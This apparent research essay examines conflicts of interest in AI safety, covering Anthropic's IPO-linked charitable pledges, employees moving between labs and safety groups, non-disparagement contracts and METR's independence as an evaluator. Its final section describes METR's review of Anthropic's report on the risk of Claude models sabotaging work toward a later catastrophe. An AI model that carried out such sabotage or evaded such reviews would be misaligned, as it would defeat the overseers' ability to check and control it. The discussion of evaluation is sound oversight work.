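Employees' pledges are smaller, but Anthropic adds to them. For relatively early employees, it gives three shares for every share they donate, reportedly on up to half of their equity. It matches later employees' donations one for one, on up to a quarter of their equity. An early employee with $10 million in stock can give $5 million and Anthropic will add $15 million, for a total of $20 million. A later employee with the same holding can give $2.5 million, which Anthropic will double to $5 million. About half of the staff take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

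These promises are firmer than the founders'. At least one employee has described their pledge as legally binding, and Anthropic set aside more than 550 million shares, according to its prospectus, to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could come to about $53 billion. The final amounts will depend on the share price and on whether employees keep their promises. If the estimates are right, the company would add about $2.30 for every dollar pledged, so roughly two thirds of the pledged money must come from people who qualify for the 3:1 match.

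Anthropic also created a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, published when the plan still needed stockholders' approval, reported that the fund is a company Anthropic wholly owns, not a separate charity. The board can choose to add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half, starting at $124.50 a share. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political contributions. The first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and Anthropic has said the fund might also make large donations to nonprofits.

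TechCrunch's total of $156 billion covers the fund, the employees' pledges and the match. It appears to leave out the founders' $112 billion, which would raise it to about $268 billion.

A nonprofit hoping for this money has the most reason to be careful when the giver can still change their mind. If Anthropic objected to a charity's work, it could refuse the charity money from its own fund, and a founder could drop a planned gift. With matched donations, the employee chooses the charity and may disagree with management. Some employees might well want to fund criticism of the company, which would then have to match their gifts.

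### A stake without shares

A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares can still lose funding when their price falls. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, half of it in Anthropic stock, and spends 10% of its assets each year. If the stock loses half its value, the foundation has $7.5 billion left and its yearly budget drops from $1 billion to $750 million. All its grantees then compete for less money, even if the foundation had always paid them by selling other investments.

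Expected donations can have the same effect. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion and mentioned expectations of "considerably more future funding for this kind of work" in its announcement. Berger said his organisation wanted to spend faster in response to such trends. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned similarly that his own donations do more good now if a lot of money will reach his favourite charities next year. GiveWell works on global health, but expected money can raise an AI safety budget in the same way, and a fall in Anthropic's valuation could then cut that budget.

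Some effective altruists saw the conflict of interest early. In 2025 one of them argued that hoping for money from allies with Anthropic wealth could lead people to go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI more harshly or tilt their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. The same person thought outsiders could reasonably expect the movement to show that this hope had not influenced its positions, and suggested a firewall between grantmakers and funders with ties to Anthropic.

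The share price alone, however, gives any one nonprofit very little reason to keep quiet. If a critical report took 1% off Anthropic's value, or about $11 billion at the offer price, a foundation with 0.8% of the company would lose $88 million. If the foundation spends a tenth of its assets each year, it would have $8.8 million less to give annually, and a nonprofit that gets 1% of its grants would lose $88,000 a year. If the report instead offended a funder the size of Coefficient Giving, which is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, a nonprofit that gets 1% of that funder's grants could lose $20 million a year.

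Fear of displeasing the donor is therefore a much more plausible reason for silence than fear of a lower share price. Much of the new money will also pass through advisers, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, who help donors choose where to give. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees but that relationships with advisers were perhaps more important. An adviser who wants to keep wealthy clients has a reason not to recommend groups they dislike, even if the clients haven't complained.

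When Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation", he replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and added that it didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He is right in the legal sense, because Anthropic neither owns nor controls Coefficient Giving. But Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new AI wealth, along with the OpenAI Foundation. So Coefficient Giving has good reason to stay attractive to people at Anthropic, even if it never takes instructions from them.

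### A rough estimate

How much the field will come to depend on Anthropic is a matter of guesswork, but the guesses can at least be explicit. This calculation uses only the founders' pledge:

1. The pledge is worth $112 billion, the reported value at the offer price.
2. Assume that the founders deliver half of it, or $56 billion.
3. Assume that a tenth of that goes to AI safety, or $5.6 billion.
4. Assume that the recipients spend 10% a year, which gives $560 million in the first year. Berger mentioned this rate when he discussed a forecast of giving from the AI boom.
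5. Assume that AI safety now receives $500 million a year. That would be a quarter of what Coefficient Giving is on track to give to all causes in 2026, with other funders left out.

On these assumptions, the field's yearly funding would slightly more than double, and about 53% of it would come from Anthropic's founders. If the share price then halved and the founders' funding halved with it, the field would lose about a quarter of its income. On the same assumptions, the employees' pledges and the match would add another $380 million a year.

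The third assumption matters most and has the least evidence behind it. If 1% of the delivered money went to AI safety, the founders would add $56 million a year, about a ninth of the assumed current funding. If half did, they would add $2.8 billion, more than five times that funding. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the wider giving would go to groups linked to effective altruism and to AI safety research. But the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will donate to a government savings programme for children.

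The field's present dependence on Anthropic is easier to put limits on, and it comes mainly through Moskovitz. If the $10.1 billion that Good Ventures reported does not already include his Anthropic shares, the shares would make up between about a fifth and just under half of the combined total at the offer price. At a fifth, Anthropic would be one large investment among many, but at nearly half, a collapse in its shares would force the field's largest funder to rethink its plans.

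### Anthropic's candour about effective altruism

Readers can only allow for a conflict of interest if they know about it. In 2025 two people at Anthropic played down the company's links to effective altruism in interviews with Wired. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the terminology, and that her impression was "that it's a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

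There are many public links between Anthropic and effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and Askell the 67th, and co-founder Jack Clark has signed it too. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Askell was formerly married to William MacAskill. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, according to Transformer. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

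The movement was also represented in Anthropic's governance through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people that gains the power to elect a majority of the company's board. At the time of the Wired article, its members included Zach Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell. A third trustee, Kanika Bahl, ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Later appointees came from other backgrounds and include Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Anthropic states that trustees own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time. A trustee from effective altruism therefore has no direct financial reason to be lenient with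 the company, and might be stricter with it than an ordinary director.

The interviews annoyed many effective altruists, and some publicly accused Daniela Amodei of dishonesty, citing her marriage to Karnofsky and the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said that both were excited about effective altruism. Others thought it was unfair to quote a wedding website. The episode is slight evidence against the claim that ties mute criticism, because people in the community criticised an Anthropic leader by name just as her company was becoming a likely source of donations.

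The best defence came from an Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist. The employee would not have said what Amodei and Askell said and found the quotes misleading in isolation, but pointed out that journalists look for the most damaging lines. The employee thought Anthropic was much closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company, but much further from it than an actual effective altruist organisation. The employee also noted that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists, so the movement is not simply the company's ally.

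Askell's statement is easier to defend than Amodei's. Dagens PS cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former employees who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge, equal to about 1% of Anthropic's staff of 5,300. But the links are concentrated among the founders, who make the main decisions and have pledged the most money. Amodei may well have stopped thinking of herself as an effective altruist, but her remark that the term was outdated is harder to defend, because the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was then one of the trustees overseeing her company.

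## What happens to criticism when people move between labs and safety organisations?

A job ties a person to a lab more tightly than the hope of a donation does, because it usually brings a salary, shares, colleagues and a contract. Many people in AI safety take jobs at labs, and some later leave for evaluators, governments or rival labs. If ties mute criticism, the effect should show in what these people say before, during and after their time at a lab.

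### How many people move

There seems to be no reliable count of people who move between labs and safety organisations. MATS, one of the field's main training programmes, is a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Its recruiting notice, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, reported that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and that more than 200 were at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. That total includes both the labs and bodies that are supposed to check them, so it doesn't show how many people went to either.

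MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It listed between 50% and 100% of each cohort under "frontier lab", without defining the term, and nearly everyone under "AI safety org" as well. If those figures are right, at least three quarters of these alumni belong in both categories, which is hard to believe. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The survey is more useful on how people get jobs: 24 respondents credited the programme with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Someone who needs a reference has a reason not to antagonise the mentor's employer, though MATS did not ask about that.

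Another researcher went through 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The researcher used no formal definition and admitted to "eyeballing it a bit". The estimate also excludes the labs' safety staff, whose silence would matter most to this question.

Job advertisements give a rough idea of demand for staff. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analysed AI safety and security listings from the three years to March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. AI labs placed 645 (18%), nonprofits 440 and public institutions 386. Anthropic placed 253, more than all universities together. But one listing can lead to several hires or none, and many senior posts never appear on the board.

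80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* noted fewer safety-relevant listings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. Part of the fall at OpenAI may be due to 80,000 Hours' own choices about what to list. In 2024 the manager of its job board wrote that they had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety and now listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety roles. So a community organisation openly criticised OpenAI while continuing to send it applicants.

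People move between labs, nonprofits, funders and government. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded the AI evaluation organisation now called METR. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to nonprofit research and then, in 2024, to the US government's AI Safety Institute. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith both went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic and wrote unusually openly about their conflicts of interest.

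### Karnofsky's route to Anthropic

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), he wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking but that people could easily think he did. He wanted to get away from the power a funder has over people it might fund. He also thought his marriage to the president of an AI company made it more important for Open Philanthropy to be clear about his role. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

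A commenter replied that Karnofsky's conflict of interest was more alarming if he was going to influence national policy, and guessed that he might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from a pause in AI development. The commenter also asked whether he would sell the equity. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not currently plan to divest all of it, for three reasons: the decision was hers; her shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect how Anthropic was governed; and he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, "equity or no".

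His last reason is only partly convincing. Selling the shares would not have made him impartial, because his marriage could still have biased him, but it would have dealt with the financial bias, the only one that was easy to remove. His point about voting rights is stronger, since a founder who gives up votes may hand control to people who care less about safety, though any founder who wanted to keep control would make the same argument.

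Karnofsky concluded that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and that readers would have to decide how much weight to give it. He pointed out that he had publicly said he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him. He believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect, and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than the rules companies set for themselves. Someone simply protecting an investment would not take these positions, but his main project was a framework of voluntary commitments, which a company may prefer to laws.

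In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. The company did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it in February in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband to work on the company's AI*, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and not to his wife or brother-in-law. But for some weeks few outsiders knew that his conflict of interest had grown, so most readers couldn't take the change into account.

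Carnegie also later gained a link to Anthropic when its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Cuéllar's concern about AI risk had helped attract Karnofsky to Carnegie. In Anthropic's announcement, Cuéllar praised the company's leaders for their "genuine commitment" to thinking about how their work affects society.

Karnofsky supported policies like the RSP before he joined Anthropic. *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes his Carnegie work as writing about the principles behind voluntary commitments such as the RSP. He therefore seems to have chosen a company whose approach he already favoured, rather than changed what he said because of the job. But he was married to one of the company's founders the whole time, so there is no earlier period without that tie for comparison.

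Karnofsky's statements about pausing did differ before and after he joined Anthropic, though. In April 2024 he described his work as designing early warnings backed by "precommitments" to have protections ready in time, or else to pause development until they were. In a podcast interview in July 2025, six months into the job, the host asked him at what level of capability Anthropic should stop. Speaking only for himself, he said he could not "draw a line in the sand". If he ran a company with a very dangerous model and saw concrete signs that it meant harm, he would want no part of it. If he was unsure whether it meant harm, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve, such as whether other companies would stop too or carry on.

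The second answer gives a company much more discretion. It also makes the decision depend on competitors, as a structural explanation would predict. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a rule for a whole industry can be firmer than one company's plan for acting alone. He may also have learned something on the job about what such commitments can do. But critics expect this kind of shift, and outsiders can't check his private reasoning.

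### Carlsmith's terms

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and wrote some of its main research on how AI systems might seek power. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He explained his decision in a long essay, which he showed to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it.

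In the essay, Carlsmith strongly criticised his new employer, Anthropic. He gave a double-digit probability that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future, and wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing that outcome or playing an important part in it. He thought that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try.

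He joined anyway because he thought the world was probably better with Anthropic in it, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. Only a frontier lab can do some useful work, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models and giving credible warnings about it. He also argued that a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, so Anthropic's overall effect did not have to decide whether he joined. He thought the only serious justification for building superintelligence was that someone else would otherwise build it. He wanted an enforceable global limit, but did not think this meant Anthropic should shut down alone.

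Carlsmith's essay is too severe to have been written to flatter Anthropic, but he names no Anthropic executive as responsible for a bad decision. He credits the leaders with good intentions and attributes the danger to race dynamics and other incentives. Critics of the community complain about this combination of severe warnings and impersonal causes. However, Carlsmith had publicly expressed many of his views before he joined Anthropic, and his general argument would apply equally to OpenAI.

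He had also negotiated what he could say. Anthropic had to approve anything he wrote about his work there, but he could write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He would keep the communications staff informally updated. He still expected some pressure from colleagues, confidential information and the extra scrutiny readers give a lab employee. He promised to treat a serious loss of freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. He did not consider it his duty to defend Anthropic, or to speak up whenever he disagreed with it.

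A reader soon asked Carlsmith why he had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support. He answered that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but had not worked out what kind of public support it should require, and that he might still sign. Several people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed, so working at a lab did not rule out signing. His hesitation could reflect a philosopher's care over wording or an employee's reluctance to embarrass his company.

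### Does equity or friendship distort judgement more?

Carlsmith also took equity in Anthropic, which started the community's most detailed discussion of the subject. A commenter objected that a person whose job might lead them to call a model unsafe should not stand to lose large sums by doing so. The commenter didn't doubt Carlsmith's honesty, but argued that honourable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous, and that people can barely measure AI risk, so it will rarely be obvious that everything depends on one decision.

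An Anthropic employee who held equity replied that it hardly affected their decisions. They had never noticed themselves thinking about their shares when they argued inside the company for things that would cost Anthropic money. They had pledged half their equity to charity, but colleagues who cared about the same causes held far more, so they would have had "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" for Anthropic to succeed even without their own shares. They thought that friends, colleagues, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know distorted judgement far more than equity did. They estimated that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered at least ten times as much as the equity.

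Another participant pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this and did not expect to convince outsiders.

Although the employee did not intend it, the 99% argument applies equally to people outside the company who care about the causes its staff will fund.

Another participant agreed that friends might well distort judgement more than equity does, but drew the opposite conclusion, that people should refuse the equity and also plan for the influence of their friends. That is the better inference, because having one large bias is no reason to accept a smaller one, especially when declining shares is easier than avoiding the influence of friends.

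Another participant in the discussion thought that holding shares helps employees argue for costly safety measures, because they can point out that they would lose money too. The participant thought this worked only inside the company, because the public often assumes that warnings of extinction are good for business.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and thought that refusing equity would remove much of the financial part of it, though even a cash salary gives people a reason not to make trouble. But he was not willing to turn down so much money lightly. He wanted to be able to donate it, and he also had personal reasons, including security, career freedom and helping his family. He decided to accept the equity for now and said he might give it up later. He also discussed paying all safety staff entirely in cash without lowering their total pay, which would remove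 the shares without penalising people for working on safety.

The size of the bias probably depends more on the risk of losing the job than on the share price. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares and will receive another $1 million in shares only if they stay. A public criticism that took 1% off the share price would cost them $30,000. If they lost their job over it, they would lose the $1 million and their salary, and might lose some friends. Nobody in the exchange offered data on how employees with and without equity behave, so the comparison between money and friendship is based on introspection.

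### Contracts

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that also forbade them to mention it. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign, although he expected refusing to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal shows that the clause could not silence everyone, but also indicates how much an employee had to be willing to lose.

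After the report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known about the provision. OpenAI then released former employees from their promise not to disparage the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. One commenter guessed that this exception covered the people who left to start Anthropic and perhaps a few other senior staff. If so, Anthropic's founders may have a contractual reason not to criticise OpenAI's leaders, separate from any shared beliefs or friendship. Their contracts are not public, so this is unconfirmed.

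Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In mid-2024 a member of the community wrote that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. An Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never linked the terms to vested equity and was now removing them. He added that anyone who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

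A defender noted that someone who turned down ordinary severance would lose a few weeks' or months' pay, whereas OpenAI's staff had risked everything they had earned. OpenAI's staff were therefore under much more pressure to sign, but the public loses the same information once someone has signed either agreement. Anthropic's correction was also narrower than a full release. For instance, it was unclear whether a complaint about an executive's honesty would have counted as a safety concern.

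Since January 2026, a California law has barred frontier AI developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. It covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not cover a researcher who trains models without that responsibility. It also does not protect someone who simply denounces a chief executive on social media.

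### The critics who left

Some of the harshest criticism of named leaders comes from people who once had close ties to them. In May 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said on a podcast that Altman had lied to the board several times and given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account filled in some details missing from the board's announcement six months earlier. In April 2025 Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, submitted a declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He described Altman as a person of low integrity who had lied to employees about what he knew of the exit agreements.

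These are individual explanations, and they show that working at a lab does not permanently stop people from naming its leaders. Markov's statement is weaker evidence than Toner's because he was attacking the head of a rival company.

People leaving Anthropic have so far offered a different kind of criticism. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* covered Mrinank Sharma's exit in February 2026. In his letter, Sharma warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and said he was proud of what he had done at the company.

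Jacob Coxon was much more direct when he resigned in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He accused both of racing to build superintelligence and said he was leaving the industry. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others did not*, Lichtenberg (2026) observed that people had said much the same before, but this time the posts reached more than 100 million people.

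Coxon's case is unusually informative because money evidently did not control what he said about either Anthropic or OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He criticised OpenAI in the same terms as Anthropic, although he still owned OpenAI equity. Axios contrasted him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably after their shares had vested.

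But his explanation was still largely structural. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared for the future because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at the company justify pushing ahead, which puts some of the blame on their judgement. His remedies included agreements between labs to slow down and a temporary ban on some advances. He had no Anthropic shares to protect, had just left and had the world's attention, yet he gave roughly the explanation that critics attribute to ties. He had plainly stopped protecting the company, though he might still have been sparing former colleagues.

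Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. This is first-hand testimony of muting, though from one witness. It concerns how frightened people are, and he did not say that they privately blame their chief executives. He said they want to be credible with the public, which fits strategic restraint better than loyalty or greed.

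### Before, during or after?

Some current employees criticise their labs publicly. The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with Coxon.

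Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Coxon had said that the company was not acting responsibly, and Hubinger agreed about the danger but did not repeat the accusation. Stanciuc took the exchange as evidence of a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone. The two posts also fit a more sceptical reading, that employees are free to describe the risk as vividly as they like provided they don't blame the people in charge.

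The timing of criticism was easier to see at OpenAI. In June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter asking the companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements and let staff raise concerns publicly. Five of the seven former OpenAI employees signed by name, while all four current ones signed anonymously. A current Google DeepMind researcher also signed by name. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that people at OpenAI had criticisms they felt unable to make openly while they worked there.

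Harsh criticism from former employees therefore doesn't show that current employees speak freely. Former employees may be voicing criticism they held back while employed, or they may have left soon after changing their minds. Only a record of what they said before leaving, in private as well as in public, could distinguish these explanations.

Departures also change the balance of opinion inside a lab. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 100 safety researchers, 30 of whom think its leaders are reckless. Each year 30% of these critics and 10% of the others leave, and the lab fills every vacancy from a pool in which one person in ten is a critic. About 23 of the 100 are critics after one year, and about 17 after two. The staff now view the leaders more favourably, although nobody has changed their mind, and there are more critics outside the lab.

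Selection also happens when people join labs. Carlsmith said he was more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have been joining some of its competitors. He also worried that Anthropic was absorbing so much of the field's talent that people might become less willing to speak out against it, and he accepted that he was adding to this problem.

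## Do safety evaluators go easy on the labs they depend on?

A third-party evaluator that criticises a lab risks losing the access it needs to do its work, just as an employee who does so risks losing their job. The best documented case is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems.

TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. METR began in 2022 as part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano led, and became a separate organisation in December 2023.

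### What METR needs from the labs

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that labs normally charge for. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and doesn't say how much they are worth. A well-funded nonprofit could presumably pay for much of this usage itself.

Evaluators depend on labs to voluntarily let them test unreleased models or read internal documents. When METR's staff tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, they were bound by confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what they found. METR later insisted that nobody should call those tests audits. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026) that evaluators have privileged access but "whether explicitly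 or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost". This dependence could discourage criticism even if a lab never threatened anyone.

METR also has its own confidentiality rules. In February 2026 it described a six-level system that covers its relationships with labs and its funding as well as secret models. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. These rules protect the labs' secrets, which is part of why labs give METR access. They also make it hard for outsiders to learn what METR agreed to in return.

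METR's staff have personal ties to the labs too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some lab staff. Karnofsky was once an unpaid advisor to METR, and METR's profile of him disclosed his family and financial ties to the labs. METR also recruits people who might otherwise work at a lab, so its staff may well want to work at one later.

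METR also has a less obvious, intellectual conflict of interest. It prototyped the approach behind policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and in September 2023 it explained why it found such policies promising. Many developers have since adopted them. When METR reviews a lab's safety case, it is partly judging whether an approach it promoted works.

### Who pays METR

METR's first large funding came through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to support ambitious charities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its share at about $17 million. On 14 August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. The donors listed on its website include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK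 government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are not named, but the list ends with "many others".

The list does show one funding link between METR and an Anthropic investor, Jaan Tallinn. It includes money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. METR does not publish how much it received this way, so the link may matter very little.

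While raising money in 2025, METR said it was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. It gave this as an example of how it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* page now rules out any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", but doesn't say when or why the policy changed.

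The old limit was generous, since an evaluator that gets 49% of its income from the staff of the companies it evaluates could hardly call itself independent. The rule would also have become more awkward as Anthropic's employees prepared to give away money that, as Karnofsky had noted, could reach the company's potential reviewers. METR has now given up that money, a real sacrifice for an organisation that competes with labs for staff. But the ban covers employees and not investors, and it isn't clear how it applies to employees' gifts to pooled funds whose managers then choose METR. METR receives money from such funds, including Longview Philanthropy's.

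METR's conflict of interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments. Protos reported that, according to the policy, METR has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company.

### Bass's chain

On 14 September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass called for a Congressional investigation of Anthropic's ties to METR. Dario Amodei had just proposed that frontier labs give outside evaluators employee-like access, naming METR as an example. Bass (2026) argued that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll" because METR's funding depends on the value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. The evidence for the five steps in this argument varies a great deal.

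| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A foundation connected to Moskovitz holds Anthropic shares | Moskovitz has said so | Documented |
| The foundation is Good Ventures, and the shares are most of its portfolio | Its latest available tax filing does not name Anthropic, and estimates of the stake differ about threefold | First part inferred, second part unsupported |
| Good Ventures pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants | Coefficient Giving has said so | Documented |
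| This money supports METR | Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million to ARC, METR's parent, in 2022; METR's current list names neither funder | Documented for 2022, unsupported for the present |
| METR therefore cannot afford to harm Anthropic | Bass infers this from the other links | Unsupported |

The fourth link matters most. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is otherwise very critical of how AI safety is funded, concluded that METR had deliberately moved away from Coefficient Giving's money. Some of that money could still be reaching METR through an unnamed donor or a pooled fund, and METR could settle the question by publishing a complete list of its donors and the amounts they gave. Protos quoted replies from Moskovitz and Alexander Berger about who holds the shares, but neither reply addressed METR's funding.

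Bass also called Good Ventures the "overwhelming funder" of the network around Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed 30 to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding. That is a newsletter's rough figure, but it suggests that Coefficient Giving is the dominant funder, though most of the tracked money comes through others.

Even if the fourth link held, the fifth would not follow. Suppose Coefficient Giving had supplied a tenth of METR's $71 million, and half of the wealth behind Coefficient Giving was Anthropic stock. If the stock lost half its value, that wealth would fall by a quarter. If Coefficient Giving then cut every grant by a quarter, METR would lose about $1.8 million, or 2.5% of its total. Losing access to Anthropic's models and staff would surely hurt METR more.

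Bass's theory is also hard to test. He argues that METR and its funders gain both from Anthropic's success and from public fear of AI. If so, they would benefit from either a reassuring review of Anthropic or an alarming one, so almost any finding would fit his theory.

His argument works better for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which he accuses of spreading "AI Doom". Protos found $3.7 million in grants to Tarbell in Coefficient Giving's grant archive, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says donors have no control over its reporting.

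Gyges's case against METR is stronger because it does not depend on money. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR staff who deal with Anthropic would often fail that standard. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot revoke the authority of a government supervisor who works inside it. This does not show that METR has softened a finding, but it means readers have to trust METR's professionalism, which Gyges praises, more than they would an ordinary auditor's.

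### How METR has judged Anthropic and OpenAI

The published record does not show that METR reviews Anthropic more gently than OpenAI. If ties to Anthropic muted METR's criticism, its reviews of Anthropic should be the gentler ones.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. METR thought the exercise came much closer than earlier ones to the scrutiny it wanted. It also warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

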